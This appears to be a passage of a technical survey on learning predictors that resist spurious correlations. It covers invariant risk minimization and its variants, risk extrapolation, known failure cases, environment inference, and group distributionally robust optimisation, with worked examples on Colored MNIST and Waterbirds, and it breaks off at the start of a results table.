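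Fixing the classifier closes the loophole. This costs nothing in principle, because the representation can absorb whatever the classifier would have done. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself and set $w$ to the number 1. The penalty then becomes the squared derivative of each environment's risk with respect to $w$, evaluated at $w = 1$. This gives IRMv1, the practical version of IRM:

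$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

Training never changes $w$. The derivative only shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the risk in that environment. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the average loss.

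For squared error, the derivative is $2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\Phi - Y)]$. In the regression example, ordinary training on both environments gave the rule $\tfrac{1}{16}X_1 + \tfrac{15}{16}X_2$. Its derivative is about +0.59 in the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and −0.59 in the one with $\sigma^2 = 20$, so slightly smaller predictions would reduce the error in the first environment and slightly larger ones would reduce it in the second. Ordinary training adds up the risks, so the two derivatives cancel. IRMv1 squares each derivative before adding them, so they can't cancel and the rule is penalized.

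The causal rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has a derivative of zero in both environments. The only other linear rule with this property always predicts zero. Its total risk is 60, compared with 30 for the causal rule, so the average-loss term excludes it.

A finite $\lambda$ brings the model close to the causal rule without reaching it. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the best linear rule in this example still gives $X_2$ a weight of about 0.12. The penalty is also non-convex, so the result of training can depend on the starting weights.

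### How many environments the linear guarantee needs

A predictor that is invariant in the training environments may still fail in others. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it will not fail in a linear setting with enough diverse training environments. They assume that the label depends on some hidden variables $Z_1$ in the same way in every environment, with noise that is independent of $Z_1$. The inputs are a fixed linear mixture of $Z_1$ and other variables $Z_2$, which can have any correlation with $Z_1$ and the noise. They also assume that a linear operation can recover $Z_1$ from this mixture.

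Let $d$ be the number of inputs and $r$ the rank of the representation, roughly the number of independent features it keeps. The theorem requires

$$|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}| > d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

With 20 inputs, a representation that keeps 10 independent features needs more than 12 environments, and one that keeps a single feature needs more than 39. The environments must also be *in linear general position*, meaning each must add information the others do not. Two random halves of one dataset would not count as two environments. For the small images common in machine learning, with about a thousand pixels, the theorem would require hundreds of environments unless the representation kept nearly all of the input.

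The requirement may be stricter than necessary. Arjovsky and colleagues used only three training environments in simulations with ten causes and ten effects of the label. Across eight versions of the task, some with unmeasured common causes or mixed-up inputs, IRMv1 estimated the causal and non-causal weights more accurately overall than ordinary training or ICP. ICP was again conservative, rejecting most variables as causes, so it gave little weight to non-causes but also missed many causes.

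Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear models such as neural networks, so the evidence for using IRM on images comes from experiments.

### The Colored MNIST experiment

The main test of IRMv1 on images was Colored MNIST, the task described earlier. In training, colour predicts the label better than shape. The label is 0 for digits below five and 1 for the rest, with 25% of labels flipped at random. The colour disagrees with the resulting label in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The difference between 20% and 10% is the only sign in the training data that colour is unreliable.

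Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks ten times with each method. The table gives the average accuracy and its standard deviation:

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| Ordinary training on images without colour | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
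| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training scored close to what a rule based on colour alone would achieve, which is 85% in training and 10% in the test environment. IRMv1 scored almost 17 percentage points lower than ordinary training in the training environments but about 50 points higher in the test environment. Its test accuracy was about six points below that of the network that never received the colours, although IRMv1 had no information about which feature to ignore.

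The IRMv1 network still did about four points better in training than in the test, which suggests it used colour to some extent. Arjovsky and colleagues also checked how often each value of the network's output went with label 1. This frequency was nearly the same in all three environments except at extreme outputs, where they suspect there were too few examples to estimate the differences well.

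This is good evidence that the penalty can work in a neural network, but the task suits the method unusually well. The task has one spurious feature, whose link to the label clearly differs between the training environments, and the relation between shape and label is exactly the same in every environment.

### Equalising the risks

In Colored MNIST, there is a simpler sign that a model relies on colour, which is that its error rate differs between environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) builds on this idea. Its main method, V-REx, adds a penalty on the variance of the risks across the $m$ training environments:

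$$\min_f \; \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\big) + \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f)$$

Suppose risk is the error rate. A rule that uses only colour has risks of 0.20 and 0.10 in the two training environments, with a sum of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025. A rule that uses only shape has a risk of 0.25 in both, with a sum of 0.50 and a variance of zero. Ordinary training, with $\beta = 0$, selects the colour rule. Once $\beta$ exceeds 80, V-REx selects the shape rule because its risks are equal, even though they are higher in both environments.

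The word "extrapolation" refers to what equal risks imply about more extreme environments. The test environment in Colored MNIST continues the trend from 10% to 20% disagreement all the way to 90%. Its distribution equals 8 times that of the 20% environment minus 7 times that of the 10% environment. The risk of any fixed model follows the same formula, so the colour rule will have a risk of

$$8 \times 0.20 - 7 \times 0.10 = 0.90$$

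The shape rule will have a risk of $8 \times 0.25 - 7 \times 0.25 = 0.25$. If the training risks are equal, the risk stays the same however far the trend continues. Minimising the worst training loss protects only against mixtures of the training environments, in which no weight is negative. A second version of the method, MM-REx, minimises the worst risk over combinations whose weights can be negative, down to a chosen limit.

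Requiring equal mean squared error across environments can also identify the causal weights. This is guaranteed in a linear model if the inputs include all the causes of the label and the environments include three different interventions on each input. ICP instead compares the whole distribution of the residuals.

On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 71.5% accuracy in training and 68.7% in testing, while MM-REx reached 72.4% and 66.1%. These results are about as good as those of IRMv1, whose settings the researchers reused. They note that some of the scores in their comparison came from tuning on the test set, which developers could not do for an environment they have never seen.

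The methods differed more when the researchers also varied the mix of classes, digits or shades of colour between the training environments. V-REx did better than IRM in all three variants. To check that poor settings were not to blame, the researchers tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. In the most unbalanced cases, IRM never beat chance, and V-REx did so in only 4.4% of trials with unequal classes, 23.7% with unequal digits and 2.0% with unequal shades.

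V-REx can choose the wrong rule when some environments are noisier than others. In the regression example, the causal rule has risks of 10 and 20, with a variance of 25. The pooled rule, which relies on $X_2$, has risks of about 0.92 and 0.96, with a variance close to zero. Both terms of the objective are lower for the pooled rule, so V-REx selects it over the causal rule whatever the value of $\beta$. IRMv1 handles this example correctly because extra noise in the label raises the risk of the causal rule without changing the best multiple of its predictions. The researchers confirmed in simulations that V-REx does poorly on such tasks.

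### Matching features or matching prediction rules

Another family of methods tries to make the distribution of features, $P(\Phi(X))$, the same in every environment. *Adversarial domain adaptation*, for example, trains a representation so that a second network cannot predict from it which environment an input came from. IRM instead tries to keep $P(Y \mid \Phi(X))$, or at least the expected label given $\Phi(X)$, stable across environments.

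The two aims can conflict. In the earlier example, a method that matches feature distributions would reject the feature that detects retinal damage because damage is more common at one clinic than the other.

Matching features can also make a classifier worse. Arjovsky and colleagues describe two environments that differ only in the frequency of the label 1, which is 50% in the first and 90% in the second. If the features have the same distribution in both, the model predicts 1 equally often in both. A model that is accurate in the first environment predicts 1 about half the time, so its accuracy in the second can be at most 60%. (Arjovsky and colleagues give a limit of 20%, which appears to be a mistake.) Ordinary training in the first environment would have produced a classifier that also worked in the second.

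*Conditional* matching avoids this problem by comparing the features separately for each label, so that $P(\Phi(X) \mid Y)$ is the same in every environment. It could solve the original Colored MNIST task as well as IRM does, because the digits and labels have the same frequencies in all three environments. But suppose that digits below five make up 50% of the images in one environment and 80% in another, with 25% of labels flipped in both. The prediction rule is stable, because an image of a low digit has the label "low" 75% of the time in both environments. However, the share of images labeled "low" that show a low digit is 75% in the first environment and 92% in the second, so conditional matching would treat the digit's shape as an unstable feature.

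*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* cites a theoretical argument for matching prediction rules instead. Koyama and Yamaguchi proved that, under fairly general assumptions, predicting from the most informative representation with a stable $P(Y \mid \Phi(X))$ minimizes worst-case risk. In anticausal tasks, however, a change in label frequencies can make $P(Y \mid \Phi(X))$ unstable. Conditional matching can still keep the useful feature in that case, but IRM needs the correction for label frequencies that Wang and Veitch describe.

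## Why can invariance methods miss the stable predictor?

An invariance method rejects a predictor whose relation to the label differs between training environments. It fails if a predictor that uses spurious features passes this test, or if several predictors pass and the method selects the wrong one. Researchers have found both problems in IRM and related methods, mostly in models simple enough to solve exactly. Many of these failures would occur even with unlimited data from every training environment.

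### Too few environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues study a model in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and determines the distribution of two kinds of hidden features:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The core features $z_c$ relate to the label in the same way in every environment. The mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ of the unstable features $z_e$ depend on the environment $e$. The input mixes the core and unstable features, and a suitable function could recover them from it. The *optimal invariant predictor* is the best classifier that uses only the core features.

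Suppose the mixture is linear and contains $d_e$ unstable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, IRM finds the optimal invariant predictor if the number of training environments $E$ exceeds $d_e$. If $E \le d_e$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, IRM's best solution uses unstable features.

The threshold comes from counting equations. Take a weighted sum of the unstable features, $p^\top z_e$, where the weights $p$ have length 1. The best classifier multiplies this sum by $2p^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$, so the sum looks invariant if there is a number $c$ such that

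$$p^\top \mu_e = c\,\sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

This gives $E$ equations in $d_e + 1$ unknowns, the entries of $p$ and the number $c$. With $d_e$ or fewer environments, there is always a nonzero solution. With $d_e + 1$ environments, zero is usually the only solution.

The earlier example of background and lighting, whose sum had a strength of 3 in both training countries, fits this model. If background and lighting each have a noise variance of 1, a classifier that uses only their sum is wrong on 1.7% of the training pictures. Suppose a classifier that uses only the core feature is wrong on 6.7%. IRM then selects a classifier that uses both the sum and the core feature, which is wrong on 0.5%. In the third country, where background and lighting each had a strength of −1, this classifier is wrong on 61% of the pictures.

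The theorem requires fewer environments than the one by Arjovsky and colleagues. With ten core and ten unstable features, it requires more than ten environments, compared with more than twelve. The difference is much larger for images, because the new threshold depends on the number of unstable features, not the number of pixels. If only five unstable features affected a set of photographs, and the mixture were linear, six environments would be enough. But Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have many more unstable features than environments. They also extend their results to several alternatives to IRM, including V-REx.

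In some settings, a predictor that satisfies the full IRM constraint in almost any two environments satisfies it in all of them. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proves this for inputs and labels that take finitely many values, in environments whose distributions depend analytically on some parameters. (An analytic function is so smooth that its values in any small region determine it everywhere.)

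The two results differ because of the number of representations available. A finite set of inputs allows only finitely many groupings, and almost any pair of environments is enough to identify every unstable one. The Gaussian model allows a continuum of weighted sums, so one of them can fit the particular training environments. The finite result also assumes exact knowledge of each environment's distribution, which no image dataset provides.

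### Predictors that are invariant only near the training data

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that follows different rules inside and outside the region of the training data. They place a ball around the mean of the unstable features for each label in each training environment. If an input's unstable features fall inside a ball, the predictor uses only the core features. Otherwise it uses all the features, with the weights ordinary training would give them.

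In high dimensions, nearly all samples from a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its mean, so a slightly larger ball contains nearly all of them. With 100 unstable features of variance 1, this distance is about 10, and balls of radius 14.1 leave out at most about four training examples in a million. Inside the balls, the constructed predictor is identical to the optimal invariant predictor, so its IRM penalty is close to zero. The share of examples outside the balls falls exponentially with the number of unstable features, and no realistic dataset would contain enough of them to expose the different rule the predictor uses there.

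If an environment's means lie far outside all the balls, the second rule applies to almost all of its inputs, so the predictor behaves there like an ordinarily trained one. If the unstable features' relation to the label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor's error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a term that is small for distant environments. This bound assumes that the training environments are similar enough for the ordinary classifier's weights on unstable features to work reasonably well in each of them.

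The theorem proves only that such a predictor exists. To find it, training would have to produce a network that detects where its training data end and switches rules there, and nothing in the proof suggests that gradient descent does this. Kamath and colleagues object that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which allows the representation to memorise them. They also cite an argument that IRM can improve on ordinary training only if the environments overlap substantially. The construction is still a good reason not to treat a low IRM penalty as evidence of safety in distant environments.

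### A penalty weaker than the constraint

Full IRM allows the classifier on top of the representation to be any function. IRMv1 only checks whether multiplying all the predictions by a constant would reduce the risk. Kamath and colleagues use a two-bit version of Colored MNIST to show how much this simplification can matter.

The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first bit, $X_1$, represents the digit's shape and differs from the label in 10% of cases in every environment. The second, $X_2$, represents the colour and differs from the label with probability $\beta$, which is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. Only two predictors satisfy full IRM, one that always predicts zero and one that predicts 0.8 or −0.8 depending on the shape.

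To find what IRMv1 accepts, let $a$ be the prediction when both bits are +1 and $b$ the prediction when the shape is +1 and the colour −1. Flipping both bits flips the sign of the prediction. For squared error, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is zero when the average squared prediction equals the average product of prediction and label:

$$a^2(0.9 - 0.8\beta) + b^2(0.1 + 0.8\beta) = a(0.9 - \beta) + b(\beta - 0.1)$$

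Both sides of the equation are linear in $\beta$, so a predictor that satisfies it for two values of $\beta$ satisfies it for all of them, and adding environments cannot rule it out. Matching the terms in $\beta$ gives either $a = b$ or $a + b = 1.25$. With $a = b$, the solutions are 0 and 0.8, as in full IRM. But $a + b = 1.25$ gives two more solutions that both use the colour, $(a, b) = (0.956, 0.294)$ and $(0.294, 0.956)$.

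IRM minimises the average loss among the predictors it accepts, and here $(0.956, 0.294)$ has the lowest. The table gives mean squared errors:

| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Training, $\beta = 0.2$ | Training, $\beta = 0.25$ | Test, $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| IRMv1 with a very large penalty weight | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

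(Kamath and colleagues report half the squared error. For ordinary training in the test environment they give 0.28, but the weights they list produce 0.30.)

IRMv1 relies on the colour more than ordinary training does, and more so as the penalty weight increases. New training environments would lead it to the right predictor only if they brought the average $\beta$ to between about 0.29 and 0.71. Relying on the colour harms only confidence, however, because the shape determines the sign of all three predictors. Each would classify 90% of cases correctly in every environment.

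The failure also depends on the amount of label noise. Solving the same equations for other noise levels shows that the additional solutions exist only if the shape disagrees with the label in less than about 14.6% of cases. In the original Colored MNIST, which is IRMv1's best-known success, the figure is 25%, so the problem cannot arise and IRMv1's constraint selects the same predictor as full IRM.

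Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured digits, with 100 random choices of settings for each method. With the original noise levels, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ordinary training. With the noise levels of the two-bit example, the two methods did about equally well, although the exact solution suggests that IRMv1 would do worse. In both cases, choosing the settings by the training environments gave IRMv1 a poor model. With the original noise levels, the chosen model had a higher test loss than always predicting zero.

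*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) traces the weakness to how IRM enforces invariance. IRM never compares environments directly. For squared error, it requires the average label among inputs with the same prediction to equal that prediction in every environment, so the average label for a given prediction is the same in all of them. IRMv1 requires only that two averages, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$ and $\mathbb{E}[\Phi^2]$, match within each environment. Both can change from one environment to the next, so IRMv1 doesn't require any quantity to be the same across environments.

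Their alternative, MRI, compares environments directly and requires the average prediction for each label to be the same in all of them. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that $\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$ be the same. In the two-bit example this quantity is

$$0.9a - 0.1b + \beta(b - a)$$

which is independent of $\beta$ only if $a = b$. MRI-v1 therefore rejects both of the additional solutions. Huh and Baidya prove that it finds invariant predictors in linear problems with enough environments, and they report nearly optimal results on image tasks. But they assume that the labels have the same frequencies everywhere. In the earlier example where low digits made up 50% of one environment and 80% of another, the full MRI criterion would reject the digit's shape, as conditional matching did.

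### Several invariant predictors, and finite samples

Even with the full constraint, IRM can face a choice between invariant predictors, and the training data may not show which one has the lower worst-case risk. Kamath and colleagues construct environments with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each −1, 0 or +1. The average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$, so either feature alone gives an invariant predictor, but no predictor that uses both is invariant. $X_1$ is zero a third of the time in every environment. $X_2$ is zero less often in the training environments, so it is informative more often there and IRM selects it. In other environments $X_2$ is nearly always zero, and a predictor based on it is little better than a guess. The increase in error is small in this example, with half the squared error rising from at most 0.47 to almost 0.50, but IRM has not selected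 the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk.

Sampling error also makes a predictor that is invariant in the population look slightly unstable in a finite sample. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by changing the noise levels of three training environments by at most half a percentage point, and only the predictor that always outputs zero still met IRMv1's condition exactly. The penalty therefore needs a moderate weight, which can grow with the sample size, but they know of no principled way to choose it.

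### Core features that determine the label

Colored MNIST assigns each digit's colour based on its label after the random flips, so the colour carries information about the label that the digit's shape does not. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call the core features in such a task *partially informative*. Core features are *fully informative* if, once they are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. Ahuja and colleagues argue that core features are fully informative in most human-labelled datasets, because annotators look at the animal and not at the pasture. Annotators might use the background if the animal were blurred, but such pictures are rare.

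Fully informative core features seem to make the task easier, but they can deprive the invariance test of its force. Let $x_1$ be 1 for the shape of a cow and 0 for that of a camel, and let $x_2$ be 1 for grass and 0 for sand. The shape determines the label, and the background matches it with a probability that is above one half but varies between environments. A linear classifier answers "cow" if

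$$w_1\left(x_1 - \tfrac12\right) + w_2\left(x_2 - \tfrac12\right) \ge 0$$

Every classifier with $w_1 > |w_2|$ labels all the training pictures correctly in every environment. Zero is the lowest possible error rate, so all of these classifiers satisfy IRM's constraint when the risk is the error rate. This would be true even with infinitely many environments. With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, the background doesn't affect the label as long as $x_2$ is 0 or 1. But a camel on unusually green ground, with $x_2 = 3$, gets a score of 0.75 and the label "cow".

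The outcome therefore depends on which values the features can take in new environments. Ahuja and colleagues analyse linear classification with fully informative core features that lie within a bounded range and leave a gap between the classes. They distinguish three cases:

- If core features can take values outside their training range, no algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error. Several boundaries separate the training classes equally well, and they disagree about some of the new inputs.
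- If new environments contain only combinations of core and spurious features that also occurred in training, ordinary training and IRM both succeed. They may do so even with some weight on spurious features.
- If core features stay within the values seen in training but spurious features do not, ordinary training and IRM both fail.

Linear regression does not need the first restriction, because exact values at enough points determine a linear rule everywhere. A class label shows only which side of the boundary an example is on.

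To handle the last case, Ahuja and colleagues add an *information bottleneck*, which favours representations that carry as little information as possible while still predicting the label well. They measure this information by its entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin flip. If cows and camels in the example are equally common and the background matches the animal 90% of the time, a representation that keeps both features has an entropy of about 1.47 bits. Shape and background each have 1 bit on their own, but predicting from the background gives 10% errors, while predicting from shape gives none. Shape is therefore the lowest-entropy representation that makes no errors.

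The bottleneck can select a spurious feature when the core features are only partially informative. Suppose the label depends on whether two core bits differ, with some noise, and a single spurious bit copies the label with less noise. The two core bits together have 2 bits of entropy and the spurious bit has 1, so the bottleneck favours the spurious bit, which is also more accurate in training. The invariance constraint can exclude the spurious bit because its relation to the label changes between environments. IB-IRM combines the two criteria by selecting the lowest-entropy predictor among the accurate invariant ones.

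Ahuja and colleagues prove that the combination works in both settings, under different assumptions. When the core features are fully informative, their values in new environments must stay within those seen in training, but the values of the spurious features need not. The proof also assumes that in training each spurious feature is a linear function of the core features plus bounded noise. When the core features are partially informative, the guarantee covers linear regression and needs more than twice as many environments as inputs. Extending the guarantee to networks would require first recovering the hidden features from the input, and known methods for this need strong assumptions.

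In practice, the method replaces the entropy with the variance of the model's output, because a small variance limits how large the entropy can be. This also speeds up training. In the cow example with 90% agreement, the ratio of the background weight to the shape weight fell to 0.001. After the same training time, the ratio was still at least 0.09 with ordinary gradient descent.

Two versions of Colored MNIST illustrate the distinction. Ahuja and colleagues compared the original with a variant in which the shape is fully informative, and report these test accuracies:

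| Core feature | Ordinary training | Bottleneck only | IRMv1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partially informative (original design) | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Fully informative | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |

IRMv1 helps in the first version but barely in the second, where the bottleneck accounts for the whole gain. Combining the two was less dependable in a linear version of the cow task. The combination's error was zero with three training environments but 43% with six, where the bottleneck alone had an error of only 2%. The theory gives no reason for more environments to hurt, so the cause is probably the difficulty of balancing two penalties.

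### How much the environments differ

Rosenfeld's threshold is a number of environments, but ten nearly identical hospitals are not much more informative than one. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, use a separation parameter $\gamma$ to measure how much environments differ. Among examples with the same core features, they compare the average value of each spurious feature between environments. The parameter $\gamma$ summarises the largest difference across the spurious features.

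For a linear model with Gaussian variables, they derive the number of examples per environment at which it becomes possible to identify the core features:

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $k$ the number of core dimensions and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments. Well below $n^*$, no method can estimate the core features reliably. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the amount of data required, and lowering $\gamma$ from 0.6 to 0.1 multiplies that amount by 36. If $\gamma$ is zero because the spurious features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data is enough.

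The formula assumes that the environments differ only in how strongly the label affects the spurious features, and that they differ along every spurious direction. The second assumption requires at least $d - k + 1$ environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. This is the same as Rosenfeld's threshold. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones, but the formula supports this only when both groups have at least that many environments.

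Their simulations used 20 features, 4 of them core, and usually four environments, whereas the formula would require 17. But the task was easier than the general one because each feature was either core or spurious and the method only had to choose four of them. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features among those selected from 20%, the level expected from random selection, to 100%. In another comparison, using ten times as many examples raised the share from 70% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues say diversity produced the largest gain, but the second comparison started at 70% and so could improve by at most 30 percentage points.

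They also report results on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, which need careful reading. On Colored MNIST with 2,000 training examples, a network given only grey digits scored 93%, IRM 91% and ordinary training 90%. These scores are not comparable with the 2019 scores. In the original design, the flipped labels limit any rule that ignores colour to 75% accuracy, and ordinary training scored 17%. The new version was far easier for an ordinary network, and must have had much less label noise or a different way of scoring.

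On Waterbirds, the "low diversity" setting had a spurious bias of 0.9 in all environments, and the "high diversity" setting had none. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74% to 86% for IRM, but it also rose from 68% to 84% for ordinary training, which does not use environments. Most of the improvement may therefore come from the weaker spurious correlation. On Colored MNIST with $\gamma = 0$, IRM's worst-group accuracy was 61%, compared with 54% for ordinary training. In theory, environments provide no useful information in that case, so something else must explain IRM's advantage.

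### Whether a computer can find the stable features

Enough diverse data can determine the core features without making them easy to find. Zhou and colleagues describe a family of tasks in which an exhaustive search would succeed with a moderate amount of data. But an algorithm that solved these tasks quickly, with a running time that grows no faster than some power of the task's size, would contradict an assumption about another problem.

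In the problem assumed to be hard, the label depends on a weighted sum of a few variables among many, and a learner has to find out which ones. Zhou and colleagues copy this problem into every environment and add one spurious variable, equal to the label times an environment-specific strength, plus noise. An algorithm that recovers the weighted sum in the combined task would also solve the original problem. The argument works with just two environments.

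No one has proved that the assumed problem is hard. Zhou and colleagues relate it to the *planted clique* problem, in which an algorithm must find a hidden set of fully connected points in a random network, but they do not claim that the hardness of planted clique implies the hardness of their problem. A simple version of their problem is easy because each variable's correlation with the label reveals the hidden direction.

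The theorem gives little reason to think that spurious features themselves make learning slow. An algorithm can easily spot the spurious variable because its covariance with the label differs between environments. The hard part is finding the predictive direction among many that are stable but useless, and this would be just as hard in a single environment with no spurious variable.

In simulations, exhaustive search reached a given accuracy with up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method, though these simulations did not use the hard problem from the proof. Zhou and colleagues also list conditions under which fast methods work, for instance when the correlation with the label visibly changes between environments for every spurious feature but for no core feature. They suggest measuring how much these correlations change, using the features of an ordinarily trained network. If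 they change little, data from more varied environments will probably help more than additional data from similar ones.

### Data without environment labels

Many datasets do not record which environment each example came from. Without further assumptions, an algorithm cannot work out the right division into environments from the pooled data.

Suppose that two features, $A$ and $B$, each agree with the label in 80% of examples and are independent of each other given the label. There are at least two ways in which such data could arise from two equally large environments:

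| Explanation | Agreement of $A$ with the label | Agreement of $B$ with the label |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ is stable | 80% and 80% | 70% and 90% |
| $B$ is stable | 70% and 90% | 80% and 80% |

If the features are also independent given the label within each environment, both explanations produce the same pooled distribution, so no algorithm can determine from the pooled data which feature to keep, however many examples it has. Knowing which environment each example came from would be enough to identify that feature.

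Methods that infer environments must therefore add an assumption from outside the data. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) assumes that a reference model, usually one trained in the ordinary way, relies mainly on the spurious feature. It divides the examples into the groups that make this model violate the IRM condition most strongly, then trains an invariant predictor on those groups.

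This assumption is reasonable on Colored MNIST, because an ordinary network relies on colour. A division chosen to expose that reliance separates the images whose colour matches the label from those whose colour does not. Colour then predicts opposite labels in the two groups, while shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both. But if the reference model relied on shape, the same procedure would separate the images by whether their shape matches the label. Colour would then look stable and shape would not, so the method would discard the core feature. With $A$ and $B$ above, the result would depend on which feature the reference model used.

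*ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) instead learns to divide the data using additional information about each example, such as when or where it was collected. The method needs the core features' relation to the label to stay the same across all values of this additional variable, and every spurious feature's relation to the label to change with it. If the variable is the year of a photograph, the method can detect a background whose link to the label changes over the years, but not one whose link stays constant during the period of collection and changes only afterwards. It may also reject a core feature if annotators changed their labelling rules during that period.

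## How do robust optimisation and reweighting reduce the harm?

Robust optimisation and reweighting give more influence to the training examples that break the spurious correlation. Robust optimisation does this by minimising the loss on the part of the data where the model does worst, and reweighting does it by changing how much each example counts. Both can work with a single dataset as long as it contains some of these examples, whereas invariance methods need data from several clearly different environments.

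### Choosing which distributions to guard against

*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) trains a model to minimise its highest expected loss over a chosen set of distributions, $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\min_f \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

If the set contains only the training distribution, DRO is the same as ordinary training. The out-of-distribution risk defined earlier has the same form as the DRO objective, but its set includes unobserved environments. To use DRO, developers need a set whose worst case they can estimate from the training data.

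One option is a ball containing every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. A common version uses the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which considers every subset that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the training data. The worst-case loss is then the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses. CVaR requires no group labels, and if $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss on any group.

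However, the examples with the highest losses may not be the ones that break the spurious correlation. In Colored MNIST, a rule based on shape is wrong on the 25% of training images with flipped labels, while a rule based on colour is wrong on about 15%. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the shape rule is wrong on all of its worst quarter of the data, and the colour rule is wrong on about 60% of its worst quarter. If the loss is the error rate, this version of DRO therefore selects the colour rule, as ordinary training does. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) warn in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that such broad sets of distributions can make a model too pessimistic, because it prepares for implausible ones.

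They use a narrower set, which contains only mixtures of known groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. The objective becomes

$$\min_f \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$. Suppose developers divide Colored MNIST into four groups by label and colour. The colour rule is wrong on every image in two of the groups, while the shape rule is wrong on 25% of the images in each. This objective therefore prefers shape. The price is that someone has to identify the spurious feature and record it for every training example, though the model does not need this information in use.

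### The Group DRO algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues minimise this objective with an algorithm called *Group DRO*, which gives every group a weight $q_g$ and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the average loss $L_g$ of each group on a batch of training examples.
2. Multiply each group's weight by the exponential of its loss times a step size $\eta$.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
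4. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

The second and third steps amount to

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta L_{g'}}}$$

Suppose two groups have equal weights, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and the step size is 1. The algorithm multiplies the weights by 1.22 and 2.72, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.31 and 0.69. If the losses stayed the same, the next weights would be 0.17 and 0.83. But the model is now learning mainly from the second group, so that group's loss should fall. Once it is lower than the first group's, the weights start to move back.

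Practical step sizes are much smaller. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) used 0.01, which would move the weights in the example only to 0.498 and 0.502. With such small steps, the weights depend on losses over many batches, so one unusual batch has little effect.

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which trained on whichever group had the highest average loss at the time, was unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that the worst-group loss of their own algorithm approaches the best possible value, with an error bound that halves when the number of steps quadruples. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose performance can depend on how the groups are weighted in the first few epochs. Yadav and colleagues kept the group weights equal for the first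 two epochs before letting them change. Without this, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was about 5 points lower, which they attribute to overfitting on noisy minority examples.

### Why large networks need strong regularisation

A large network can fit every training example. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, so the average and worst-group losses are both about as low as they can be. A different model would barely lower the worst-group loss that group DRO minimises, even if this one fails on new examples from the minority groups.

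Sagawa and colleagues showed this in 2019 with pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with ordinary training first and Group DRO second:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
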